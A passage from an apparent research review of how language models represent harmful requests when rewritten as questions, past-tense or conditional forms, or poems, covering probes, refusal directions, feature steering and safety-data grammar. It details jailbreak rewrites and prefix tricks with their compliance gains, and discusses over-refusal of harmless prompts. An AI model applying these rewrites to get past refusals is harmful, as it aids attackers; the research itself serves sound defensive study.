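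In all seven models, probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions recognised fewer HarmBench and AdvBench prompts than probes trained on BeaverTailsEval. In six of the seven, the ForbiddenQuestions probes also flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. This fits the explanation that the probes responded partly to question form, because Dolly contains ordinary questions, for example about the difference between hardwood and softwood. But they can't have responded to question form alone, or they would have made many more mistakes on Dolly.

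Probes trained on a more varied set of prompts had higher detection rates. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compiled 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions and harmless prompts, trained a probe on all but one, and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, again at the last layer, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench, compared with 15% and 42% for the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model. The gain on HarmBench was smaller, from 7.5% and 29% to 42.8%. Moving the probe from the last request token to the last token before the reply raised the HarmBench rate to 65%.

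So the activations contained much more information about harmful requests than the narrowly trained probes detected. Fomin's probe may still rely partly on phrasing, since some of its training sets may resemble AdvBench in style. Its AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time, so the activations contain dataset-specific cues that a probe could use.

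Those cues are difficult to remove. Fomin identified 14 sparse autoencoder features that seemed to act as dataset shortcuts, but deleting them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while projecting out random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify harm, so removing them may also remove some of the information about harm.

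When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96% to 100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. This shows that the models can recognise these harmful prompts, but they might work out the answer only because they were asked.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, provide some evidence that asking a model to classify a message changes its activations. They added a short classification instruction after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On unseen datasets this raised AUC by up to about 4 points in Llama and Gemma, and by less in Qwen, where it was already high. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as one to choose between "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that the resulting probe detects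 actual harmfulness, but their result suggests that a probe on the request alone may underestimate what the model could work out about a poem if asked.

### Harmful prompts without alarming words

Alarming vocabulary is the easiest surface cue to separate from harm, because many harmful requests contain no alarming words and many harmless ones contain some. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) fixed the word list and the labels, then sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. Kwon then measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused the prompts and how a harm probe scored them at the last prompt token.

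| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

Alarming words in a harmful prompt make no difference to refusal and almost none to the probe, so neither can depend mainly on those words. The comparison between the harmful groups is better controlled than the one between the harmless groups, because both harmful groups come from AdvBench and share its general phrasing. The harmless groups come from different datasets, so the difference between 59% and 8% could partly reflect other features of XSTest, as Kwon acknowledges.

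Alarming words can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so Kwon repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses only 63% of plain harmful prompts. This model refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, so the words have a small effect. Harm has a much larger effect, since the model refused only 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

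The third row of the table also suggests that harm and refusal are separate. Qwen refused most of the harmless prompts with alarming words, although the harm probe gave those prompts low scores. The words seem to trigger refusal without making the request register as harmful. This agrees with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that wrongly refused harmless requests sit near the harmless cluster at the last token of the request.

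Such refusals can also distort the measured similarity between harm and refusal directions. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kwon found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction computed on XSTest, and took this as evidence that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew the claim. On XSTest, harmfulness and refusal differ mostly because models refuse harmless prompts that sound alarming, so the refusal direction partly reflected the alarming wording. Joad and colleagues found a similarly low cosine for refused harmless requests, which might have the same cause.

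Kwon's experiment varied vocabulary and left other aspects of style alone. Kwon had trained the probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, so a high score for AdvBench prompts without alarming words is also what one would expect from a probe that had learned AdvBench's typical phrasing. There is some evidence that it had. The probe's average score was 0.97 on AdvBench-style prompts but only 0.49 on the harmful prompts in XSTest, whose phrasing is different. It still gave those higher scores than XSTest's harmless prompts, which averaged 0.21, and the AUC between the two groups was 0.79. The probe therefore detects some harm in unfamiliar phrasing, but a researcher who saw only the fall from 0.97 to 0.49 could easily think the model had missed half the harm. (Some of the fall may be real, if XSTest's harmful prompts are milder than AdvBench's.)

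Adding a second source of harmful prompts to the training set made the probe more sensitive, but it also raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the probe flagged from 12% to 64%. More variety among the harmful prompts doesn't solve the problem if the harmless ones stay the same.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a better-matched training set, XSTest. Its harmful prompts were written to share alarming words with its harmless ones, so those words alone don't identify the harmful prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. The activations therefore separate harmful from harmless requests better than these text features do, even without chat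 training.

Much of this advantage disappeared on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. In one model, the probe was only 0.03 better. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds.

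Surface style also includes grammar, not just vocabulary. In *Mood Matters* (2026), for instance, requests phrased as commands or statements were refused most often, whether they were harmful or harmless. The refusal rates for harmless requests were 25% for commands and 30% for statements.

### Information that the model does not use

Even if a probe read harm correctly in every style, that would not show that the model uses this information. The researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and the probe can read the activation along any direction that separates the training prompts. The model's later layers may read along other directions. Suppose they read only the first number in the example at the start of this section. A probe could still classify the training prompts perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not affect the model's reply.

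Probes often detect information that the model probably doesn't use. For example, a classifier can tell from a model's activations which dataset a prompt came from, although the model has no obvious use for this information. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the first layer, before most of the model's processing, and those were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data.

In an exploratory draft that a forum rejected, Maruyama and Pace report that a probe separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 even near the start of the model's training, when its weights were nearly random. A network at that stage can't have learned what harm is, but its activations still carry enough information about the words of the prompt for a classifier to tell the two sets apart. When the test prompts used different vocabulary, the AUC at the early stages dropped to between 0.6 and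 0.8, and it was high again by the end of post-training. The source is weak, but the nearly untrained network is a useful baseline for how much a probe can achieve from the text alone.

Steering and ablation can show whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not whether it represents only harm. Suppose again that the later layers use only the first number, and that a researcher adds the contaminated direction (2, 3) to a harmless command. The model may refuse because the addition raised harm by 2, even though most of the added vector is phrasing. The result would seem to confirm that the researcher had found a harmfulness direction.

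If the researcher uses this direction to measure restyled prompts, the phrasing part will affect the score even though the model ignores it. A harmful question scores 13 and the same request as a command scores 4, with no change in what the later layers receive. So a direction can pass a steering test and still be unreliable for comparing prompts in different styles. The same limit applies to the reply inversion test by Zhao and colleagues, which is good evidence that their harmfulness direction carries harm but does not show how much phrasing it also carries.

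### What a convincing style experiment needs

To separate the effect of harm from that of style, researchers need to pair each harmful request with a harmless one and write both in plain wording and in the new style. The harmless request should keep the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible. Researchers also need to check that the restyled harmful request still asks for the same thing, because if the rewriting softens it, the probe's harm reading will fall because the request is less harmful.

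Let $H$ and $B$ be the average harmfulness projections of the harmful and harmless requests, with a subscript for plain or styled wording. The share of the original gap that survives restyling is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{H_{\text{styled}} - B_{\text{styled}}}{H_{\text{plain}} - B_{\text{plain}}}$$

In the earlier example where verse itself lowered the reading, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was 2.5 in both prose and verse. The share kept is therefore 1, and there is no evidence that the model stopped detecting the harm. If the harmless poem had scored 0.5, the same as the harmful one, the share would be 0. Averages can hide much overlap between individual prompts, so researchers should also report the AUC within the new style.

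*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) uses this design with transformed text. A probe trained on the plain pairs separates them almost perfectly in layers 16 to 20. On the transformed pairs, its AUC is only about 0.8 in those layers and little better than chance in early ones. Both members of each transformed pair have the same style, so a uniform shift caused by style cannot explain the lower AUC. But the probe's direction may be wrong for transformed text.

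Researchers can check for this by training a probe on several styles, with harmful and harmless prompts in each, and testing it on a style left out of training. If it succeeds where a probe trained only on plain text failed, the model's activations contained information about harm in a direction that the plain-text probe missed. Training a probe on the target style would give weaker evidence, because the probe might learn peculiarities of that particular set of poems or stories. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much of the result the text alone can explain.

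Researchers should also avoid using the same threshold for different styles. Tsatsos found that a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Someone who set a threshold on plain text and applied it to poems could see a similar drop and wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the harm.

The last requirement is a causal intervention, to find out whether the lost harm signal explains the lost refusal. Researchers can add the missing amount back, but they should first subtract the part of the drop that also occurs in harmless requests:

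$$\text{amount to restore} = (H_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{styled}}) - (B_{\text{plain}} - B_{\text{styled}})$$

In the verse example this is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, so nothing needs to be restored. Adding the full 2.5 would raise the harm reading above its normal level for that style.

An alternative is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry* patches activations from the plain harmful request into the run on the transformed one, and reports that the model's weaker response to harm in transformed text contributes to its failure to refuse. Such an experiment should also patch in activations from the harmless counterpart, since any large replacement may disrupt whatever was keeping the model compliant. In one of Kwon's experiments on the model's reply, patching in either the average harmful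 activation or the average harmless one restored refusal in every case.

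## Does changing only the grammar of a request weaken refusal?

Grammar is a good first test of restyled requests because a command can become a question while keeping its topic and most of its words. In the first well-known result, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past and allowed 20 attempts at each. GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate rose from 1% to 88% with these questions, and to 61% with questions about the future.

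This rewriting turned the commands into questions and also put them in the past tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues separated the two changes in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful commands from JailbreakBench and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other forms: a statement, a conditional (which puts the request as a hypothetical), a nominalised version (which turns the main verb into a noun), a passive question, and active questions in the present, past and future. They did the same with 100 harmless requests on related topics.

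### How much harmful compliance rises

The team tested 16 chat models from eight families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten replies from each model to each harmful request and counted the request as answered if at least one reply was harmful. The conditional form had the highest harmful compliance rate in every model. The increase over commands ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. Larger size did not reliably protect a model, since in three families the larger model had the larger increase.

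Allowing ten tries makes small differences look large. If a single reply is harmful with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

This gives 10% when $p$ is 0.01 and 65% when $p$ is 0.1, so a rise of 9 points per reply becomes a rise of 55 points over ten tries. Similarly, the worst-case increase for the smaller Gemma-2 2B, which the team used to study the mechanism, was 60 points over ten tries but only 24 points for a single reply made of the most likely token at each step. The single-reply figure is a better measure of how grammar affects a typical reply, though the ten-try figure matters to someone worried about persistent attackers.

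A classifier called WildGuard judged the replies. It agreed with a human on 110 of 120, and in nine of the ten disagreements it labeled a reply a refusal when the human labeled it compliance, so the compliance rates are more likely too low than too high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of only 0.61 for the same classifier against a larger set of human labels.

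The single-reply results for Gemma-2 2B cover harmless requests too:

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 75 |
| Statement | 2 | 70 |
| Passive question | 10 | 92 |
| Present question | 11 | 84 |
| Future question | 12 | 84 |
| Past question | 17 | 83 |
| Nominalised | 21 | 87 |
| Conditional | 24 | 92 |

Changing a command to a question matters more here than changing the tense. Present-tense questions got 11 harmful answers, and putting them in the past tense added only six. Statements got almost none, so dropping the command form does not by itself weaken refusal.

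When requests were phrased as conditionals instead of commands, the model answered 24 more harmful requests and 17 more harmless ones. If the conditional form had hidden the harm, the gap between the numbers of harmless and harmful requests answered should have shrunk much more. It fell only from 75 to 68, and it is between 66 and 82 in every form. The model still told harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, but refused fewer of both. This favours the account in which the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, though the evidence comes from one small model and one reply per request.

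### Is it still the same request?

Changing the grammar of a request can change what the user is asking for. If a command to write a fraudulent letter becomes a question about how people once wrote such letters, the user is now asking for information instead of a letter. Klerings and colleagues checked by hand that their rewrites were linguistically correct, but they don't report how many kept the original intent.

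In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and collected one reply to each version from each of five commercial or large open models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate model judged that the intent had survived in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect or hypothetical questions.

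Those indirect questions lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 10 points in four of the five models. But harmful answers also fell by 4 to 12 points in three models, and rose by less than a point in the other two. Some of the questions had presumably become vague enough to answer safely. The judge compared each reply with the original request, so a harmless answer to a softened question did not count as a successful attack. In the older *SORRY-Bench* tests, six of eight models also answered harmful requests slightly less often when they were phrased as questions.

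So the conditional form doesn't weaken refusal in every model or every test. Zhou and colleagues used other models, another rewriting method and one reply instead of ten, and any of these could explain the difference. They still found that form matters for individual requests. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording got a harmful answer in at least one of the other four forms. Running the original wording five times on two of the models produced no new failures, so this was not just random variation between replies. The forms that led to harmful answers varied from request to request.

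### What a probe with 70% accuracy can establish

To find out whether models still register the harm, Klerings and colleagues used a centroid probe, which compares a prompt's activation with the average harmful and the average harmless one. At each layer $l$ they averaged the activations over the tokens to get $h_l$, subtracted the training average, and computed

$$s_l(h_l) = \cos(h_l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_l, \mu^l_{\text{benign}})$$

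They then averaged the scores over the layers and classified the prompt as harmful if the result was zero or more. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless training prompts, subtracting the overall average leaves two centroids that point in opposite directions, so the score is twice the cosine between the activation and the difference in means. The probe is therefore an ordinary harmfulness direction with a fixed threshold, except that it pools all tokens and layers instead of using only the last token of the request.

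The team trained the probe on 70% of the commands and tested it on the other 30% of the requests in all eight forms. The probe was about 70% accurate on every form, while harmful compliance varied widely. They concluded that the representation of harm is stable across grammatical forms.

This test is better designed than most because it includes harmless requests in each grammatical form, on topics close to the harmful ones, and uses the same threshold throughout. A large shift caused by grammar alone would therefore have lowered its accuracy. The results give little support to the idea that the instruments measure only style.

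But 70% accuracy is not very high when guessing gives 50%. Suppose the probe misses 30 of 100 harmful conditionals and the model answers 24 of the 100, as Gemma-2 2B did. All 24 could be among the 30 the probe missed, so a stable average can't show that the model represented the harm in the requests it answered. Showing that would require comparing the probe's scores for answered and refused requests in the same form, which the paper does not do. The test sets are also small. With 60 prompts, the standard error in a single split is about 6 points, enough to hide a modest drop in accuracy.

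The probe may also be stable because rewriting a command as a question keeps most of the topic words, and the paper has no word-count classifier for comparison. Still, the probe's results make it unlikely that a change of grammar removes most of the harm signal.

OpenAI's o1 models reason at length before they reply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summary of this reasoning often mentioned that the past-tense request might be harmful, and the model then answered because the question was historical. These summaries may not show why the model answered, but if they are accurate, the model detected the danger and still treated the request as acceptable. This may sometimes be the right judgement, and the o1 replies were often less specific than the original request required.

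### Finding features upstream of refusal

If the model still represents the request as harmful, something else about the request must be weakening refusal. To look for it, Klerings and colleagues traced the refusal direction back to earlier layers, using a method from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025).

In Gemma-2 2B, the refusal direction comes from layer 15 at the last template token. Let $R$ be the projection onto it there. The gradient $\nabla R$ at an earlier layer is a vector that records how quickly $R$ changes when each number in the earlier activation changes. For a sparse autoencoder feature with direction $d_i$, a small addition of size $\varepsilon$ gives

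$$R(x + \varepsilon d_i) \approx R(x) + \varepsilon \,(d_i \cdot \nabla R)$$

The dot product $d_i \cdot \nabla R$ therefore ranks features by how strongly a small increase in each would push the model towards refusal. If the gradient is (2, −1), a feature along (1, 0) scores 2, so adding 0.1 of it raises $R$ by 0.2. A feature along (0, 1) scores −1, so adding 0.1 of it lowers $R$ by 0.1.

The choice of prompt matters because the gradient only describes small changes around that prompt. Lee, Breck and Arditi used three handwritten harmless prompts that were close to being refused, because they suspected that when a model already refuses firmly, $R$ is saturated and the gradient would be uninformative. For a prompt about hugging someone, the top features were features of content, specifically sexual content and violence. Adding them made the prompt seem more harmful, and the model refused.

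To find features related to grammar, Klerings and colleagues computed the gradient on harmful conditionals that Gemma had answered and averaged the scores for each of layers 1 to 5. They discarded any feature that was equally active, on average, in commands and conditionals from separate collections of text. From the rest, they kept the 50 highest-scoring features in each layer that were more active in commands. They then read the features' automatically generated labels and picked out those that seemed to be about grammar or phrasing.

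The grammar filter is fairly loose, since any non-zero difference passes. The commands came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions, while the conditionals came from another corpus, so a feature could differ between them for reasons unrelated to grammar. The researchers also chose the final candidates by their labels, so the search shows that some grammar-like features can raise the refusal signal, but not that they matter more than content features.

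### Steering the command feature

The team focused on one feature in layer 5, whose label describes imperative verbs and commands. Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms. When the researchers added the feature at every prompt token, at 1.5 times its maximum natural activation, the model refused all 97. It also refused about 55% of the 592 harmless requests it had previously answered (49% to 66%, depending on the form). Three randomly chosen features, added at the same setting, made it refuse an average of 18% of the harmful requests.

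Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft AND gate, which needs both a harmful request and command-like grammar. They cite as support their finding that three models almost never refused everyday commands. But the same pattern would appear if harm and grammar each added to the projection independently. Suppose refusal needs a projection of 4, harmful conditionals have a projection of 3, harmless but suspicious-sounding requests range from 1 to 3, and steering adds 2 to everything. The harmful requests would then all reach 5, and about half of the harmless ones would pass 4. To show that grammar and harm interact, the researchers would need to find that the same steering raises the projection more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

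The opposite intervention had much less effect. When the team suppressed the feature in the 100 harmful commands, Gemma gave harmful answers to only 8. The team reports a figure of 23% for harmless compliance, where Gemma went along with the request but wrote nothing dangerous. When told to write a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty, for example, it lamented a world without their wisdom. The paper concludes that syntax seems to be "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". "Necessary" is too strong, because Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals without any steering.

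It is also unclear whether the feature represents grammar. Phrases beginning with "how to" aren't commands, yet two other features whose labels mention such phrases made the model refuse 96% and 91% of the same harmful requests. In Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the team found comparable features labelled as instructions or as getting guidance. Steering them turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals. All these features may represent the user's wish for instructions. That wish is partly a matter of meaning, and a hypothetical question may express it more weakly than a command does.

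### How much of the effect runs through the feature?

The 100% figure depends on how the researchers set the steering strength. They tried a range of strengths and chose the one that pushed the refusal projection of conditional prompts furthest above the average for refused prompts. Steering that far past the refusal boundary will usually produce refusals. The random features are a useful control, but the researchers tested them at a setting chosen for the command feature, not at the best setting for each. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can cause refusal, but not how much of the natural difference between commands and conditionals it explains.

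*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) sets out the quantities that would answer this. The natural indirect effect is the part of a change that passes through a chosen component, and the natural direct effect is the part that bypasses it. Write $R(g, m)$ for the refusal projection when the request has grammar $g$ and the feature has activation $m$, and let $m_{\text{com}}$ and $m_{\text{con}}$ be the feature's normal activations for a command and for the matching conditional. Then

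$$\text{total effect} = R(\text{con}, m_{\text{con}}) - R(\text{com}, m_{\text{com}})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = R(\text{com}, m_{\text{con}}) - R(\text{com}, m_{\text{com}})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = R(\text{con}, m_{\text{com}}) - R(\text{com}, m_{\text{com}})$$

Suppose a command has a refusal projection of 5 and the conditional version has 3, so the total effect of the grammatical change is −2. The researcher runs the command again with the feature set to its activation in the conditional, and the projection drops to 4.6. The indirect effect is −0.4, so about a fifth of the total effect passes through the feature. Adding the same feature to the conditional at 1.5 times its maximum could still raise the projection from 3 to 6, so a feature can have a large steering effect even if it accounts for little of the natural difference between the two versions.

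Klerings and colleagues call their work causal mediation analysis but don't report what share of grammar's effect passes through the feature. The suppression result gives a rough hint. Pushing the feature down by 2.5 times its maximum activation, far below its normal level in a conditional, produced 8 harmful answers, compared with 24 for real conditionals. If the feature carried the whole effect, suppressing it should produce at least as many harmful answers as rewriting the request. Most of the effect probably runs through other features, though such heavy suppression may also disturb the model enough to prevent a useful harmful answer.

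### Grammar in the training data

The paper traces the problem to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a chat model. The team classified the last sentence of each English prompt in three open post-training collections as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the prompts at the training stages of Olmo-3, 59% to 81% for Apertus, and 60% to 82% for Tulu-3. In addition, 96% to 97% of the prompts were in the active voice.

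A high share of commands in the training data wouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse commands, because most of them are harmless and are answered. Commands would have to be more common among refused requests than among answered ones. Suppose 10% of the training examples are refusals, and commands make up 60% of the refused requests but 85% of the answered ones. Then about 7% of commands and 23% of questions are refused, so the question form predicts refusal.

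These figures are invented, but the real data show the same pattern. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples are split more evenly between commands and questions than the collections as a whole. Klerings and colleagues respond that commands are so dominant in the remaining data that they outweigh this balance. The example suggests that such an imbalance should have the opposite effect, so the overall share of commands is poor evidence for their explanation.

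Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation for the past tense is more plausible. They suggest that past-tense requests are unlike the refusal examples in training, so refusal doesn't carry over to them. On this view, a grammatical form weakens refusal because few harmful requests in the training data use it, regardless of how many commands the data contains. Conditionals and nominalised requests may well be rare in safety data, but *Mood Matters* didn't count them.

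*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that phrasing can become tied to refusal. It examines VLGuard, a safety dataset for models that take images as well as text. Over 80% of the dataset's harmless queries begin with the same question word, while another opening word appears only in harmful queries. A model trained on this data refused nearly all the harmful queries in their original wording. When the researchers reworded each query once to begin with the common question word, the model complied with 29% of them. Paraphrases without that word had little effect.

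In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of word classes such as verb, pronoun, verb. They took a phrase from a part of the training data that contains no refusals and put it in front of 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2 7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced the phrase's words with synonyms and kept its grammar, the rate was 36%, and with random words in the same grammatical slots it was 22%. Exact wording seems to have mattered at least as much as grammar, because if grammar alone had caused the drop, the synonyms should have been almost as effective as the original phrase.

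### Retraining with varied grammar

The best evidence about the cause comes from a training experiment. Klerings and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a tenth of Tulu-3's first-stage data, with the share of safety examples cut from 10% to 1%. One version had no safety examples, a second had safety examples phrased as commands, and a third had safety examples in varied grammar. The table gives the harmful compliance rate over ten tries.

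| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

The phrasing of safety training data affects which grammatical forms of a request a model refuses. Safety training on commands eliminated harmful answers to commands and nearly eliminated them for statements, but it helped only partly with questions and hardly at all with conditionals. Training on examples in varied forms reduced the rate of harmful answers to conditionals from 85% to 8%, and the average rate across all eight forms from about 41% to about 12%. Scores on four tests of general ability barely changed.

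Training on commands can't be the whole cause. With no safety examples (the first column), the model answered 38% of harmful commands and 90% of conditionals, a difference of 52 points. Training on commands widened this to 85 points. Some of the original difference may come from pretraining or from the ordinary instruction data. The conditionals may also be easier to answer because they ask for something slightly different, a doubt that the intent measurements of Zhou and colleagues also raise.

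The varied data also made the third model worse at refusing harmful requests phrased as commands. It gave harmful answers to 23% of them, more than for any other form, whereas the second model had refused them all. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because fewer safety examples were now phrased as commands, while the rest of the training data still consisted mostly of commands to obey. They think a larger training set might reduce the problem.

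The improvement may be smaller for rewrites from other sources. The same language model, with the same instructions, wrote both the varied training examples and the test requests, so the trained model may have learned that model's typical phrasing along with the grammatical forms. A stricter test would use a different model to rewrite the test requests, or leave one grammatical form out of training and check whether the trained model still refuses harmful requests in that form.

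The results also don't include how often the retrained models refused harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, compliance with those requests fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2%, compliance fell to 24% and refusals of borderline requests rose to only 6%.

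## What does a model register when a harmful request is written as a poem?

Besides changing the grammar of a request, a poetic rewrite usually adds metaphor, line breaks and length, and it often replaces blunt words with milder ones. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 1,200 harmful prompts in prose and in verse. The overall rate of harmful compliance rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse, although one model complied slightly less with the poems. The researchers did not identify the mechanism, or which part of the poetic form weakens refusal.

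A model that gives a harmful answer must have understood the poem well enough to answer it. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that some smaller models complied less often because they couldn't decode the metaphors, though they haven't tested this. But a model can understand what a poem asks for without registering that the request is harmful, so its answers alone can't show whether it recognized the harm.

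### Reducing attention to 72 numbers

A May 2026 study examined the internals of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, as it responded to such poems. Another language model turned the same 1,200 prompts into verse, and Qwen responded to 1,197 of the prose versions and all the poems. A panel of language models judged the replies, and people verified the judgements. The harmful compliance rate was 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse. Style may not account for all of this increase, because the rewriting instructions emphasised the harm in each request, so the request in a poem may go further than the original.

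The team then examined attention. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens, and each token's weight determines how much the head draws from it. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a 200-token reply to a 100-token prompt involves 32 million weights on the prompt alone. The team summarized these weights in four ways.

| Part of the data | How the team condensed it |
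|---|---|
| Heads | kept only the highest weight at each position |
| Tokens of the reply | three phases, from early to late |
| Layers | four groups: layer 0, layers 1–4, layers 5–6, layers 7–39 |
| Tokens of the prompt | six groups: figurative language, the harmful request, neutral setup, technical terms, function words, punctuation and line breaks |

Each prompt gets 72 numbers, one for each combination of three phases, four layer groups and six token groups. One of them, for example, measures how strongly layers 5 and 6 attend to figurative language early in the reply. Language models labelled the figurative, harmful and technical passages, and a token could belong to several groups. The team chose the layer groups by looking for layers with similar attention patterns on a separate set of 40 prompts.

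The team trained linear probes on these numbers. One predicted whether a prompt was prose or verse. Two others predicted whether the reply was harmful, one using only prose prompts and the other only poems.

| Prediction | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prose or verse | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Harmful or safe reply to prose | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Harmful or safe reply to verse | 65.8% | 0.722 |

For the format probe, the team put both versions of each request in either the training set or the test set, never one in each. For prose, where harmful replies were rare, they used equal numbers of harmful and safe replies, so guessing would score 50%. More flexible classifiers did not clearly outperform the linear ones.

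From these results, the team concludes that verse changes how the model processes a prompt, in ways largely independent of whether it detects harmful content, and that a failure to recognise poetry does not explain why the poems succeed. This view is close to the recognised-but-not-refused account, but the probes provide little support for it.

### What the attention probes leave open

The 98.5% accuracy could come partly from how the team built the features. If a prose prompt contains no figurative language, the figurative token group is empty, and all twelve of its numbers show no attention regardless of what the model does. Line breaks, which count as punctuation, are another obvious difference between verse and prose.

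The poems were also 3.3 times longer than the prose prompts on average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a prompt, each token receives a weight of 0.033 in a 30-token prompt but only 0.010 in a 99-token one. Average attention per token therefore falls by a factor of 3.3 even though the head behaves the same way. Training a classifier on only the number of tokens in each group would show how much of the 98.5% the text alone can explain.

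The two safety probes tested whether attention predicts Qwen's response, not whether the model registered harm. All the requests came from a set of harmful prompts, and the labels "safe" and "unsafe" describe Qwen's replies. Testing whether the model registers harm would require harmless poems for comparison.

Even a perfect measure of registered harm might not have predicted the replies. If the model had registered the harm equally well in every poem, or missed it in every poem, the measure would be the same for the poems it answered and those it refused. An accuracy of 66% is therefore compatible with both accounts.

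Another difficulty is that the team measured attention while Qwen was writing its reply, when it may already have begun to refuse or comply. Some of what the probes detected may be a result of refusing or complying.

In the safety probes, attention to the harmful part of the request was the most important predictor of whether the reply was safe, in both formats. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that an effective nonsense string drew attention away from the harmful tokens. A long poem might do something similar. But the relationship between attention and safety was weak in Qwen, and the team did not test whether changing the attention changed the reply.

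Attention weights also show only where a head takes information from, not what information it takes. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the weight that a head at token $t$ gives to token $s$, let $x_s$ be the activation the head reads there, and let $W$ be the matrix that determines what the head copies. The head then adds

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W x_s$$

to the residual stream. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.3 to the same phrase in two prompts. If earlier layers have represented the phrase as dangerous in one prompt and innocent in the other, the head copies different information each time, but the attention weights are identical.

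The MLPs process that information further, and the team did not examine them or the residual stream. They acknowledge that the computation relevant to safety probably involves both. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) sets out measurements that could fill this gap. Its method tests how well a linear probe can read harmfulness from what each attention or MLP component adds to the residual stream. It also measures how much each addition changes the evidence for refusal. If $E(x)$ is the amount of refusal evidence in the residual stream and an MLP adds $m$, the MLP's contribution is

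$$\Delta E = E(x + m) - E(x)$$

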